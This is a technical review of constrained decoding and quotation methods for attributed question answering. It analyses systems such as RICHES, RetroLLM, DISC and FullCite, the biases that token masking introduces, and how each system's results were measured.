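Iterative search is the fairer comparison for multi-hop questions. Jain and colleagues write that RICHES beat it by 15 points of F1 on HotpotQA and 11 on MuSiQue, but the margins are that large only when RICHES uses the large PaLM 2 and iterative search uses the medium one. When both used the same model, RICHES led by 6.8 and 1.6 points. Iterative search did worse than closed-book answering on all three datasets, so beating it is a modest achievement. With Gemma, an open model with 7 billion parameters, RICHES led on HotpotQA by 1.8 points of F1 and 3.6 of AutoAIS.

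### Fifty failures

Jain and colleagues sorted 50 HotpotQA questions on which RICHES failed:

- **Index, 40%.** The proposition was missing or lacked context. "A total of 35 episodes were produced", for instance, doesn't name the series.
- **Search, 52%.** The right proposition was in the index, but the model didn't write it.
- **Attribution, 8%.** The evidence covered part of the answer and the model made up the rest.

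So in at least half of these cases, the evidence was available but the decoder missed it. The sample contains only failures, and a correct answer can also lack support, so the 8% does not estimate how often RICHES goes beyond its evidence.

The paper's examples show what went wrong, although they look like Natural Questions rather than HotpotQA. For a question about the minimum age for buying a BB gun, the model produced the fragment "18 years of age or older." An FM-index accepts any string that occurs in the indexed text, so only the prompt steers the model toward complete sentences. For another question, the model retrieved the same unhelpful sentence about a television series twice.

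At least one proposition that Jain and colleagues class as incorrect may be correct. It names D. J. Smith as head coach of the Ottawa Senators. Smith held that job in October 2021, when the copy of Wikipedia was made, so the reference answer is probably older.

All of these tests used Wikipedia, which PaLM 2 was trained heavily on. That matters more for RICHES than for ordinary search, because the model has to predict how its evidence is worded. Retrieving evidence from a company's private documents could be much harder. The tests also covered only short factual answers, and the models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

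RICHES can't gather dozens of documents for a summary either, and rewriting long documents as propositions is cumbersome. Jain and colleagues expect the beam search and the constant exchange between the index and the model to slow RICHES down, but they give no timings.

### Later systems

*RetroLLM* includes the closest thing to an outside replication, a baseline that applies plain constrained beam search to evidence. This baseline did far worse than ordinary vector-based search. Other researchers still use one model to both reason and retrieve, but have changed how it searches or what it searches.

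Jain and colleagues had suggested Monte Carlo tree search, which explores where a choice leads before the choice is made. In *Retrieval as Exploration*, Kim and Kim (2025) built such a system, FREESON. FREESON extends a string from the corpus by several tokens, lets the model continue it, and scores whether the result seems to contain the answer. They compared it with Search-R1, which pairs the same trained model with vector-based search. FREESON's F1 was lower on HotpotQA (0.44 against 0.54), equal on MuSiQue (0.20) and slightly higher on a third multi-hop dataset (0.63 against 0.61).

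FREESON then gives the model the full documents where it found its strings, so the strings serve as search terms, as in SEAL, rather than as evidence. Kim and Kim also tested FREESON on medical textbooks, and *LegalSearchLM* (2025) applies FM-index constraints to finding court cases, so the approach is no longer limited to Wikipedia.

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) also alternates free text with constrained evidence, but uses 800 million facts from the database Wikidata instead of sentences. To find out when the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* was born, the model first writes a fact naming Danny Boyle as the director and then one giving his date of birth. The model always writes a fact from its beginning, so a prefix tree is enough to constrain it. The tree takes up 95 GB on disk and adds about 1% to the running time.

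ReFactX also prevents the repetition seen in RICHES. The tree records how many unused facts remain on each branch, and the decoder closes a branch when none are left. The prompt instructs the model to answer "I don't know" if it finds no proof, but also allows it to assume that an event didn't happen if no fact records it. A reader can't check such an answer against any source.

The clearest test of what the constraint costs comes from Whitecross and Rahimi (2026), in *RecaLLM*. Their model alternates reasoning with word-for-word copying from a long prompt instead of an indexed corpus. They trained one version with the mask and one without, and otherwise used the same recipe:

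| Task | With mask | Without mask |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop questions | 63.4 | 69.5 |
| Multi-hop questions | 62.2 | 70.2 |
| Looking up a value in a long list | 96.7 | 89.5 |
| Solving a problem, then looking up a value | 92.8 | 72.1 |
| Average of all ten tasks | 71.3 | 69.4 |

The mask helped when the model had to copy a value exactly, but it reduced scores by 6 to 8 points on ordinary questions. Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that those questions depend less on exact wording, so the model benefits from more freedom. The mask was still useful in training, because a program could locate each copied span and reward the model for choosing the right passage. Removing that reward lowered the average to 65.5.

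RecaLLM's mask also lets the model copy from anything it has already written, including its own reasoning, so a span can satisfy the constraint without coming from any of the supplied documents.

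## RetroLLM and the problem of committing to a passage too early

If a constrained decoder picks a poor opening for a quotation and has no alternative in its beam, it copies a genuine sentence about something else. This is probably why RICHES needed a beam of ten to recover the accuracy it lost with a beam of one.

Researchers at Renmin University of China, Tsinghua University and Huawei built RetroLLM in 2024 to address what they call *false pruning*, in which the search drops a correct piece of evidence because its opening tokens looked worse than those of a wrong one. *RetroLLM* gives the example of a question about the capital of France. Suppose the corpus contains "The capital city of France is Paris" but no sentence that begins "The capital of France". If the model follows "The capital" with "of", which is a natural choice, it can then only write about the capitals of other countries.

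### Blocking tokens is not the same as choosing a sentence

Suppose a model gives opening A a probability of 0.9 and opening B a probability of 0.1. The corpus contains one continuation of each opening, and the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the continuation after A and 0.8 to the one after B.

| Opening | Its probability | Its only continuation | Whole sentence | Correct share of valid outputs | Share with masking and rescaling |
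|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 10% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.080 | 90% | 10% |

If the model wrote freely and a program discarded every output that wasn't in the corpus, B would make up 0.08 / (0.009 + 0.08), or about 90%, of the remaining outputs. With masking, the model instead picks A 90% of the time, because both openings occur in the corpus and the mask blocks neither. After A, the mask leaves only one continuation, and rescaling raises its probability from 0.01 to 1.

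*AdapTrack* (2025) sets the standard that a constraint should not change the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid outputs. Masking fails to meet this standard in the example, where it changes the ratio from about 9 to 1 in favor of B to 9 to 1 against B.

The inequality from Nguyen and colleagues still holds, since masking makes neither valid output less likely. Masking raises B from 0.08 to 0.1, but raises A from 0.009 to 0.9. As *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) points out, masking multiplies the probability of each valid output by a factor that is larger when the permitted tokens had less probability at each step. The outputs that gain most are therefore those where the unmasked model would usually have chosen a forbidden token partway through.

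Masking can cause this distortion even when the model gives every string the same probability. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The three valid strings should each come up a third of the time. With masking, 100 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter each, because half of all attempts start with 1 and only one valid string does. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a case with 17 equally likely valid strings where masking gives one of them a probability of 1/2.

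*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct rule for choosing the next token v:

P(v | prefix, output is valid) = P(v | prefix) × h(prefix + v) / h(prefix)

Here h is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, would produce a valid output. In the example, h is 0.01 after A, 0.8 after B and 0.089 at the start. The rule gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.089, or about 10%. A mask only checks whether h is zero, so it treats a 1% chance of a valid ending the same as an 80% chance. Calculating h exactly for a large corpus is impractical because it requires running the model on every permitted ending of every opening.

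### Does the RICHES formula need Z?

The RICHES formula divides by Z, the total probability of all valid outputs. Jain and colleagues write that Z does not need to be computed and that one can sample from the formula "by simply zeroing out the probability of disallowed continuations". This is wrong for sampling, because in the example the formula gives B a probability of 90%, while zeroing out disallowed tokens and sampling from the rest gives A 90%.

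They are right that finding the single most probable output doesn't require Z, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change the order. RICHES uses beam search to look for that output, so the mistake may have had little effect on its results. This depends on whether it ranks partial outputs by their original probabilities, as 1-PAGER does, or by rescaled ones:

| | Score of A after two steps | Score of B after two steps | Winner |
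|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of one, no rescaling | 0.009 | dropped at step one | A |
| Beam of two, no rescaling | 0.009 | 0.08 | B |
| Beam of two, rescaling | 0.9 | 0.1 | A |

A beam of two repairs the error, but only without rescaling. With rescaling, A would win however wide the beam was.

A beam of two is enough here because there are only two openings. If the corpus had 20 other openings that the model rated above B, a beam of 20 would fill up before it reached B. This is a real risk with an index of Wikipedia, where almost any short, natural opening occurs somewhere.

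Masking can understate the probability of a good output y by a factor of at most 1 / Z. The correct probability is P(y) / Z, and by the inequality from Nguyen and colleagues, the masked probability is at least P(y). GopherCite's fine-tuned model copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time without the mask. If Z is 0.75 for some prompt, the correct probability of any valid output is at most a third higher than its masked probability. A general model that has to reproduce whole sentences from an index it wasn't trained on may have a far smaller Z, so masking could understate its good outputs by much more.

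### A perfect model would have the same blind spot

*Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that even perfect relevance estimates wouldn't solve this problem. Its analysis starts with a collection of every possible document, meaning every string of m tokens from a vocabulary of k tokens, and a model that gives the exact relevance of each one to a question. The actual corpus is a random sample of this collection, in which each document appears with probability p. A mask then restricts the model's output to the corpus.

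When the model chooses its first token, it weighs each opening by the relevance of all possible documents that start that way, although it should count only those in the corpus. The mask removes openings that no document in the corpus has, but it gives the model no information about how much relevant material in the corpus starts with each remaining opening.

Wu and colleagues measure the resulting error by the KL divergence between the correct probabilities for the first token and the model's. This is zero when the two match. To give a sense of scale, it is about 0.05 if the model gives two options 65% and 35% when both should have 50%, and about 1.75 in the example with A and B. For a large vocabulary, they show that

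KL divergence ≳ 0.05 × A / p

A = (average over first tokens of √(Σ P(d | first token)²))²

Here A measures how concentrated relevance is and is unrelated to opening A. If one document accounts for all the relevance behind an opening, the sum under the root is 1, and if n documents share it equally, the sum is 1/n. So 1/A is roughly the number of relevant documents behind a typical opening, and p/A is roughly the number of those in the corpus. The error is therefore at least about 0.05 divided by the number of relevant documents in the corpus for each opening.

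If all documents are equally relevant and the corpus contains k^r of them, the bound becomes 0.05 / k^(r − 1). With a vocabulary of k = 1,000 tokens and a corpus of 1,000 documents, the bound is 0.05. With a million documents it falls to 0.00005, because each opening leads to about 1,000 documents, give or take 32, and treating all openings alike is nearly correct. The problem is serious when only a handful of documents are relevant, which seems to better describe a factual question with a few good sentences to quote.

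The 0.05 comes from chance variation in the sampling. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than one standard deviation about 16% of the time, and 2 × 0.16² is about 0.05.

The proof assumes that all documents have the same length, that each has the same independent chance of being in the corpus, and that no single document dominates its opening. The bound breaks down as A approaches 1, but in Wu and colleagues' simulations the error was largest there, at about 6. The error disappears if the model learns the relevance of documents in the actual corpus during training, so RICHES, which applies a general model to an index without training, is closer to the theory than SEAL or 1-PAGER. But Wikipedia is not a random sample of strings, so the bound establishes that the blind spot exists but does not predict how large it is in practice.

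### Beam search finds a good first result but misses others

Wu and colleagues also study beam search without any constraint. Beam search scores an opening by the total probability of everything that starts with it. Many mediocre documents can therefore outweigh one excellent document.

In the simulation, about 34 million documents share each opening. Most score between 0.4 and 2.7, while the few relevant ones score around 5,400. But the scores for each opening add up to about 39 million, and this total varies by chance by nearly 4,000 from one opening to the next, so a relevant document often doesn't raise its opening's total above the others.

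Wu and colleagues prove that when relevant documents are rare, a beam with one place for each relevant opening keeps at most about half of them, with high probability, though the highest-scoring opening is still relevant. They chose the relevant documents' scores to produce this result, and they warn that it is sensitive to that choice. If relevant documents score much higher, the problem goes away.

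They found a milder version of the same pattern on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages. Each passage's identifier is a sequence of codes, with 256 possible first codes, and a strong search model supplied the relevance scores. For each query, they took the first codes of the 50 most relevant passages. Depending on the query set, 54% to 68% of these relevant codes were among the 50 highest-scoring first codes. The highest-scoring code was relevant for 70% to 91% of queries.

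This may be acceptable in a system that shows one quotation. It is a bigger problem for questions that need several pieces of evidence, and for readers who want to know whether other passages contradict the one shown.

If beam search makes most of its errors at the start, the beam should be widest there. Yao and Zhu (2026), in *Where Beam Search Loses Top-Ranked Items*, tested this on product recommendation, where a model writes a sequence of codes for each product. They compared beam search with an exhaustive ranking by the same model. Whenever beam search missed a product in the exhaustive top ten, it had dropped that product at the first code. Replacing a constant width of 50 with widths of 100, 30, 20 and 10 kept the search budget the same and recovered between 1 and 11 percentage points more of the exhaustive top ten. On one dataset, this found 99% of the top ten, compared with 75% when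 the extra width came at the second or third code.

A quoted sentence takes many more steps to generate than a product code, so the same schedule may not work for evidence. Better search also doesn't correct the model's ranking. On that dataset of 35,598 users, the change raised the number of correct predictions only from 659 to 677.

### How RetroLLM looks ahead

The RetroLLM paper first measured where evidence goes wrong. It scored partial evidence as it grew, using a *reranker*, a model that rates how relevant a text is to a question. When the mask allowed any text in the corpus, relevance fell sharply within the first 13 tokens. It fell much less when the mask allowed only text from relevant documents. RetroLLM therefore narrows down the documents before it quotes anything, and scores the text ahead while it is quoting.

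The main model is a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task. It answers a question in five steps:

1. **Clues.** The model writes up to five short phrases that occur in the corpus, such as "The Chipmunks". A program ranks the documents that contain them, giving more weight to rare phrases.
2. **Word-based search.** A separate search model called SPLADE-v3 assigns weights to words that are likely to matter for the question. It contributes eight more clues and its own ranking of documents, and a program combines the two rankings into a short list.
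3. **Windows.** The program finds every clue in the listed documents and cuts out the surrounding text. A reranker scores each of these windows against the question.
4. **Evidence.** The model copies text from the listed documents, with a bonus for tokens that lead into relevant windows.
5. **Answer.** The model either quotes more evidence or writes its answer without constraints. It can quote up to five pieces of evidence for simple questions and ten for multi-hop ones.

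For a clue c and a document d, the formulas behind the first ranking are

weight(c) = log(N / occurrences of c in the corpus) + log(N / documents that contain c)

score(d) = Σ weight(c) × log(1 + occurrences of c in d)

where N is the number of documents. The combined ranking in the second step uses

combined score(d) = 1 / (rank by the model's clues) + 2 / (rank by SPLADE)

This weights SPLADE more heavily. Its first choice scores at least 2, and no other document can score more than 1/1 + 2/2 = 2, so SPLADE's first choice always ranks first or ties for first.

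In the fourth step, the decoder adjusts the score of each permitted token before converting the scores to probabilities:

new score = model's score + 100 × relevance of the best window that the token leads to

With a multiplier of 100, the reranker will often decide which opening is chosen. In the example with openings A and B, if it rates B's window only 0.03 higher than A's, B's score rises by 3 relative to A's. This multiplies B's odds by e³, or about 20, changing them from 9 to 1 against to about 2 to 1 in favor.

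Like h, the bonus therefore gives the decoder information about later text. But it measures whether that text is relevant to the question, not how likely the model is to write it, so it doesn't restore the model's own probabilities. Relevance is arguably more useful for finding evidence.

The system in *RetroLLM* (ACL 2025) uses SPLADE to help choose documents and a reranker to help choose words, so the paper's claim to remove the need for a separate retriever is hard to accept. The researchers concede that they still need these extra signals, and that this prevents them from training the whole system together.

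### What each part contributes

The researchers removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives average scores on the three datasets that RetroLLM was trained on.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 66.0 | 56.6 |
| Without the model's own clues | 60.6 | 52.1 |
| Without SPLADE's clues | 49.6 | 45.1 |
| Without scoring the windows ahead | 44.3 | 43.2 |
| No constraint on evidence | 41.6 | 43.0 |
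| Naive constraint on the whole corpus | 27.2 | 28.0 |

The naive constraint made answers much worse than no constraint. The model did better with evidence it made up than with real sentences about the wrong subject. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the naive version answered "Roger Maris" (a baseball player), "1903" and "Jonathan Elliot".

With good guidance, the constraint raised accuracy by 24 points instead of lowering it by 14. Most of that gain depended on SPLADE's clues and the window scores. Removing SPLADE's clues lowered accuracy by 16 points and removing the window scores lowered it by 22, while removing the model's own clues lowered it by only 5.

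The naive baseline does not fairly represent RICHES. It divided five beams into five groups and penalized similarity between them, so each group kept only one partial output. RICHES itself lost about half of its F1 with a beam of one. The baseline also copied raw Wikipedia text, whereas RICHES did much better with rewritten propositions than with ordinary sentences. The 27.2 shows how badly a simple version can fail, but a wider beam might have done somewhat better.

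F1 is probably a safer score to compare than accuracy. On HotpotQA, raising the evidence limit from one piece to ten increased accuracy from 50.6 to 68.5, while F1 fell from 44.2 to 42.7. This suggests that longer outputs score higher on accuracy, perhaps because they have more chances to mention the reference answer.

### Comparison with ordinary search

The next table shows how often RetroLLM and other systems found the right evidence. E5 is a standard vector-based search model. The other systems always returned five passages, while RetroLLM used 3.3 on average for single-hop questions and 4.2 for multi-hop ones.

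| System | Single-hop, first passage | Single-hop, up to five | Multi-hop, first passage | Multi-hop, up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.8 | 56.3 | 26.9 | 43.1 |
| SPLADE-v3 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 27.5 | 42.9 |
| E5 | 54.3 | 74.3 | 26.9 | 45.9 |
| Naive constraint | 15.7 | 31.7 | 10.6 | 20.3 |
| RetroLLM | 56.6 | 67.9 | 29.3 | 49.6 |

RetroLLM's lead over E5 for the first passage is small, and on Natural Questions alone E5 was ahead, 55.7 to 51.6. None of the ordinary search systems tested had a reranker. The obvious comparison would be SPLADE followed by the same reranker as RetroLLM, with the model reading the best passages. Without it, we can't tell whether generating the evidence token by token helps at all.

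RetroLLM had an F1 of 49.8 on Natural Questions, compared with 41.1 for plain retrieve-then-read. But RetroLLM was fine-tuned on that dataset, while the baseline used an ordinary Mistral model with a prompt. On PopQA, which RetroLLM had not trained on, its F1 was 43.0, compared with 38.6 for plain retrieve-then-read and 47.5 for the best multi-step retrieval system.

The extra machinery adds fairly little time. RetroLLM took 786 milliseconds per question, compared with 582 for plain retrieval and between 1.8 and 3.3 seconds for more elaborate systems. It processed about a third as many tokens as plain retrieval (315 against 919), but it generated most of them, which is slower than reading them.

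RetroLLM's evidence comes straight from Wikipedia, so it avoids the rewriting errors found in RICHES. The passages can still be awkward to check. For a question about the man behind The Chipmunks, the evidence starts "1972), better known by the stage name David Seville", which supports the expected answer but cuts off his real name. The training examples also list passages in order of relevance score, stopping at the first one that answers the question, so the model learns to output unhelpful passages before the useful one. The researchers did not score how well the evidence supports the answers.

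### When the look-ahead is wrong

A look-ahead bonus can only favor documents that the first stage found. *Lost in Decoding?* (Mekonnen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness in PAG, an earlier system that generates document identifiers. PAG first scores all documents quickly, using an unordered set of words for each, and keeps the best 1,000. As it generates an identifier, it gives each partial identifier a bonus equal to the highest score among the kept documents whose identifiers start the same way.

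Mekonnen and colleagues reproduced PAG's main results with the original model and index, which is good evidence that looking ahead works. They then added spelling mistakes and made other changes that kept each query's meaning. Typos could alter the list so much that the bonus gave little useful guidance, and PAG fell back to something like ordinary beam search. PAG also had trouble with queries in other languages, and translating them into English helped most.

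RetroLLM could be more vulnerable than PAG to a bad list, because it can't quote from a document that its first two steps missed. PAG can still find a document that isn't on its list, though that document doesn't get the bonus.

### Sampling without the bias

*Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents DISC, a method that corrects the probabilities directly, without a reranker. DISC generates an output with ordinary masking and rescaling and records the share of probability on permitted tokens at each step. It then accepts the output with a probability equal to the product of those shares, and otherwise tries again.

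In the example with A and B, masking produces A 90% of the time, but DISC accepts it with probability 0.01. Masking produces B 10% of the time, and DISC accepts it with probability 0.8. Each attempt therefore yields an accepted A with probability 0.009 and an accepted B with probability 0.08, so B makes up the correct 90% of accepted outputs.

DISC accepts only 8.9% of outputs here, so it would need about 11 attempts on average. To avoid long waits, Ye and colleagues limit consecutive rejections to K. After that, DISC generates K new outputs and picks one at random, weighted by the same products. With K = 4, the example takes about six attempts on average and returns B 51% of the time, far more than 10% but well short of 90%. The bias disappears only as K grows, which is why the title includes "asymptotically".

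Ye and colleagues also prove that for any Z there is some model and some set of valid outputs for which masking causes a bias of at least the order of ln(1 / Z). Their proof constructs an example with four possible outputs. They describe the result as showing that the bias is universal, but it doesn't show that every model and set of valid outputs has a bias this large.

Their experiments constrained models to lists of about five million Wikipedia titles or similar names. In the table, "masking" means an ordinary prefix tree. The first two rows use models trained for the task, and the last two use a small Llama model with three examples in its prompt. The metric varies by row, and higher is better.

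| Task | No constraint | Masking | DISC with K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching names to Wikipedia pages | 0.764 | 0.768 | 0.800 |
| Finding relevant pages | 0.588 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Finding entities in DBpedia | 0.340 | 0.600 | 0.735 |
| Finding pages to check climate claims | 0.160 | 0.271 | 0.295 |

The gains over masking are modest for the trained models. The largest gain is on DBpedia with the untrained model, as expected if Z is smaller there. Some of that gain may be noise, since DISC with K = 1 should score about the same as ordinary masking but reached 0.640.

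DISC also checks tokens faster by keeping the valid names in a sorted list on the GPU and checking only the model's 50 most probable tokens at each step, whereas a prefix tree usually runs on the CPU. On DBpedia, the whole test set took 20 seconds with one attempt and 77 with K = 4, compared with 172 for the prefix tree. On the climate claims, K = 4 was slower than the prefix tree (305 seconds compared with 235). The sorted list works for complete names, but DISC would need another index, such as SEAL's, for quotations that can start anywhere in a document.

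Correct sampling also isn't quite what a question-answering system needs. Even perfect sampling would return A 10% of the time in the example, while a beam of two without rescaling would always return B. Ye and colleagues' results support this. With a second model for matching names to pages, one attempt scored 0.776 and K = 4 raised this to 0.789, but a beam of two with K = 1 reached 0.807.

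## FullCite, which compares three ways of attaching a quotation

RICHES and RetroLLM have to find their evidence in Wikipedia. In FullCite, the relevant documents are already in the prompt, so the model only has to quote the right words from them. Yeginbergen and colleagues built FullCite in June 2026 to compare three ways of getting the same kind of citation. After each claim, the model has to name one of the documents and quote between 20 and 512 characters from it.

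In the *prompted* method, the instructions ask for word-for-word quotations, and nothing enforces them. In the *constrained* method, an automaton much like GopherCite's state machine enforces both the format and the exact wording. In the *aligned* method, the model quotes as best it can, and a program then replaces its quotation with the most similar stretch of the document it named. The program does this only if

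words that occur in both texts / words that occur in either text ≥ 0.7

One document contains a sentence that begins "Inclusive and culturally responsible learning environments affirm students value". The model copied the whole sentence but wrote "responsive" for "responsible". Each version has 14 distinct words, and 13 of the 15 distinct words across the two versions appear in both. The similarity is therefore 13/15, or 0.87, so the program restores the original.

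A token-by-token mask would have handled this badly. The same document has a heading that reads "Inclusive and culturally responsive learning environments", followed directly by a student's remark about teachers. The mask would accept the model's words as far as "environments" and then permit only the student's remark or the end of the quotation. This is the trap that RetroLLM looks ahead to avoid. (Yeginbergen and colleagues describe their decoder as rejecting the output and starting again, so it seems to work partly as a check.)

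Alignment has its own weakness, because one word can change a sentence's meaning while hardly affecting the similarity. Suppose a model claims that a drug reduces mortality and quotes a sentence but drops the word "not". The program would put the "not" back, and the reader would see a genuine quotation that contradicts the claim.

### Scores for two models and two baselines

Yeginbergen and colleagues tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, on three datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions with an average of 1.6 Wikipedia documents each, BioASQ has biomedical questions with five abstracts each, and ExpertQA has questions from 32 fields with about three documents each.

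They also ran two baselines. In generate-then-retrieve, a form of post-hoc retrieval, Gemma writes an answer and a search program then picks the best-matching sentences from the supplied documents. The other baseline, ReClaim, places the quotation before the claim. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models for it in *Ground Every Sentence*. The first takes the question and the documents and copies out whole sentences, with its output restricted by a prefix tree of every supplied sentence. The second writes the claim from the copied sentences and the output so far, without access to the documents.

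In the table, "document" is the F1 score for citing the right documents, and "snippet" measures how closely the quoted words match the marked evidence. Human annotators marked the evidence in BioASQ. GPT-5.4 mini marked it in the other two datasets, and the researchers corrected its annotations by hand.

| Method and model | ASQA document | ASQA snippet | BioASQ document | BioASQ snippet | ExpertQA document | ExpertQA snippet |
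|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Qwen | 33.87 | 12.80 | 58.08 | 6.18 | 56.42 | 5.56 |
| Prompted, Gemma | 18.16 | 12.42 | 36.57 | 28.84 | 42.15 | 16.01 |
| Constrained, Qwen | 74.59 | 55.11 | 43.37 | 17.35 | 65.80 | 27.23 |
| Constrained, Gemma | 39.43 | 29.99 | 38.91 | 20.76 | 56.06 | 27.34 |
| Aligned, Qwen | 80.98 | 61.87 | 49.25 | 24.23 | 53.92 | 28.44 |
| Aligned, Gemma | 53.17 | 41.80 | 43.37 | 20.90 | 44.18 | 30.13 |
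| Generate-then-retrieve | 93.74 | 75.07 | 47.36 | 16.83 | 82.50 | 32.70 |
| ReClaim, Qwen | – | 58.22 | – | 43.96 | – | 33.55 |
| ReClaim, Gemma | – | 42.16 | – | 10.31 | – | 13.12 |

Alignment beat the constraint on snippets in all six comparisons, though sometimes by very little. Both did far better than prompting, except with Gemma on BioASQ, where prompting was ahead by about 8 points.

A baseline has the best snippet score on every dataset. On ASQA, that baseline is generate-then-retrieve, which uses an ordinary search program to select the evidence. ReClaim leads on the other two datasets, but only with Qwen. With Gemma, its BioASQ score drops from 43.96 to 10.31, so the method alone probably doesn't explain its lead.

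Alignment can't fully explain the gains in its own rows either. It corrects the words of a quotation without changing the named document, yet Qwen's document score on ASQA rose from 33.87 to 80.98. The two enforced methods also make the model try again when a citation is missing or invalid, and these retries probably account for much of the gain.

The document scores are also a poor measure of whether a model can tell good sources from bad, because all the supplied documents seem to be relevant. The score mostly reflects how many of them the model cites. A model that cites two of five relevant documents and nothing else gets an F1 of 57.

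### Quotations that resemble the claim

Yeginbergen and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each quotation is to its claim. They conclude that enforcement finds better evidence but lowers this similarity, though the trade-off holds mainly for Qwen. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen's similarity fell from 62.0 with prompting to 55.2 with alignment and 52.9 with the constraint. Gemma's rose from 67.4 with prompting to 71.5 with alignment and 72.1 with the constraint.

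A lower similarity score isn't necessarily bad. When prompted on BioASQ, Qwen had its highest similarity, 64.89, but a snippet score of only 6.18. Its quotations resembled its claims but had little in common with the evidence annotators marked. A model that writes both the claim and the quotation can easily make them match, and Yeginbergen and colleagues warn that this probably inflates the measure. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, rated all three methods highly for support on average, with alignment slightly ahead.

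### Retries and refusals

If the output breaks the format in either enforced method, the model starts again, up to three times. Each retry raises the *temperature*, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely, by 0.5 from a starting value of 0.7. The higher temperature helps the retry differ from the failed attempt, but it also makes copying mistakes more likely. If every attempt fails, the system replies that it cannot answer from the documents.

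On ASQA this happened for 41.7% of questions with alignment and 56.6% with the constraint, but on BioASQ for only 3.5% and 5.0%. It is unclear whether refused questions count as zero in the citation scores above. If they are excluded, the enforced methods were scored on an easier set of questions than the prompted one.

The next table shows how good the answers were, ignoring citations. The yes/no rows give F1 and the rest give ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer.

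| Questions | Citations not requested | Prompted | Constrained | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, factual | 12.49 | 26.66 | 12.50 | 15.34 |
| BioASQ, factual | 36.74 | 42.22 | 52.30 | 52.63 |
| BioASQ, list | 30.67 | 41.79 | 46.24 | 48.05 |
| BioASQ, summary | 27.01 | 38.67 | 39.94 | 42.29 |
| BioASQ, yes/no | 38.61 | 81.77 | 63.88 | 69.47 |
| ExpertQA, yes/no | 49.02 | 60.68 | 38.52 | 48.39 |

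Refusals can account for nearly all of the loss on ASQA. If refused questions scored zero and the others kept the prompted score, the averages would be 11.6 with the constraint and 15.5 with alignment, close to the actual 12.50 and 15.34. On this dataset, enforcement seems to have reduced the number of answers rather than their quality. GopherCite also refuses questions, but it does so when a reward model gives the answer a low score. FullCite refuses when the model fails to produce a valid citation, which is a much cruder signal of answer quality.

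The enforced methods gave better answers than prompting on most BioASQ questions. The exception was yes/no questions, but the prompted model cited something for only 35.6% of these, compared with about 91% under enforcement. Yeginbergen and colleagues therefore regard the prompted model's high score on them as inflated, since a bare "yes" gives the reader no evidence to check.

That is fair if the goal is a cited answer, but it doesn't explain why the bare answers were right more often. If leaving out citations improved yes/no answers, the run that requested none should have done well, but it scored only 38.61. Something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the prompt, so the first column is an unreliable measure of how much citing hurts correctness.

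### The first documents get most of the citations

On BioASQ, 81.8% of the prompted method's citations went to the first two of the five documents. With no preference for position, the expected share would be about 40%, unless the dataset lists the best documents first. Shuffling the documents would show whether the method prefers early positions or better documents.

Enforcement didn't help: the share was 82.3% with alignment and 83.9% with the constraint, and on ExpertQA it rose from 53.3% with prompting to 64.2% with alignment and 66.2% with the constraint. The enforced methods also repeated themselves more, with a duplication rate of about 26% on ExpertQA, compared with zero for the prompted method. A mask that checks only whether the words are genuine doesn't favour a new sentence over one the model has already quoted, or the fifth document over the first.

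### Knowing where a quotation should start and stop

Models often fail to copy text exactly, even when it is in the prompt. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles and code, as well as random keys. An output counted as correct only if every character matched. The table shows average scores.

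| Method | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 13.71 | 62.30 | 76.86 | 54.53 | 51.85 |
| Mask that permits only source text | 0.00 | 62.53 | 89.37 | 54.53 | 51.61 |
| CopyGen | 23.64 | 86.44 | 82.68 | 88.40 | 70.29 |

The mask made no difference on average, partly because models using it scored zero on contracts. That task required them to put each clause in a structured data format that the mask didn't allow for. With contracts excluded, the mask raised the average score by about 4 points, nearly all from gains on code.

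The mask restricts the model to source text but doesn't determine where the requested passage begins or ends. One model, asked to extract a laboratory procedure, stopped after the procedure's first sentence. Every word it copied was in the source, so a mask would not have blocked any of it. Other outputs continued past the end of the requested passage.

Zhang and colleagues built CopyGen to fix this by adding a small trained component to an unchanged model. Once the output matches a stretch of the source, CopyGen proposes how many more tokens to copy, then checks them one at a time. For each token, it takes the difference between the model's scores for the source token and the best alternative, and adjusts that difference by a learned amount. It keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one that fails. Most errors occur where the two scores are close, so a small correction is often enough.

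These results fit the FullCite scores, where alignment matched or beat the constraint. They also fit SEAL, which did about as well when a program discarded invalid strings after the model wrote them.

### Pointing to a sentence and letting software copy it

Most of the tokens ReClaim generates in a quotation involve no choice, because once the first few words identify a single sentence in the prefix tree, the mask forces the rest. The model could select the same sentence by writing its number, and a program could then copy the text. The developer Simon Willison credits an early version of this idea to Matt Yeung, who called it Deterministic Quoting.

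Anthropic offers such a feature for its Claude models. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that software first splits the supplied documents into sentences. The model writes its citations in a standard format, and software turns each one into the cited text and its location, which is a range of characters for plain text and a range of pages for a PDF. Developers can also supply their own units, such as whole paragraphs. Anthropic's *Citations* (2024), a set of worked examples, adds that the model can cite several sentences together but nothing smaller than a sentence.

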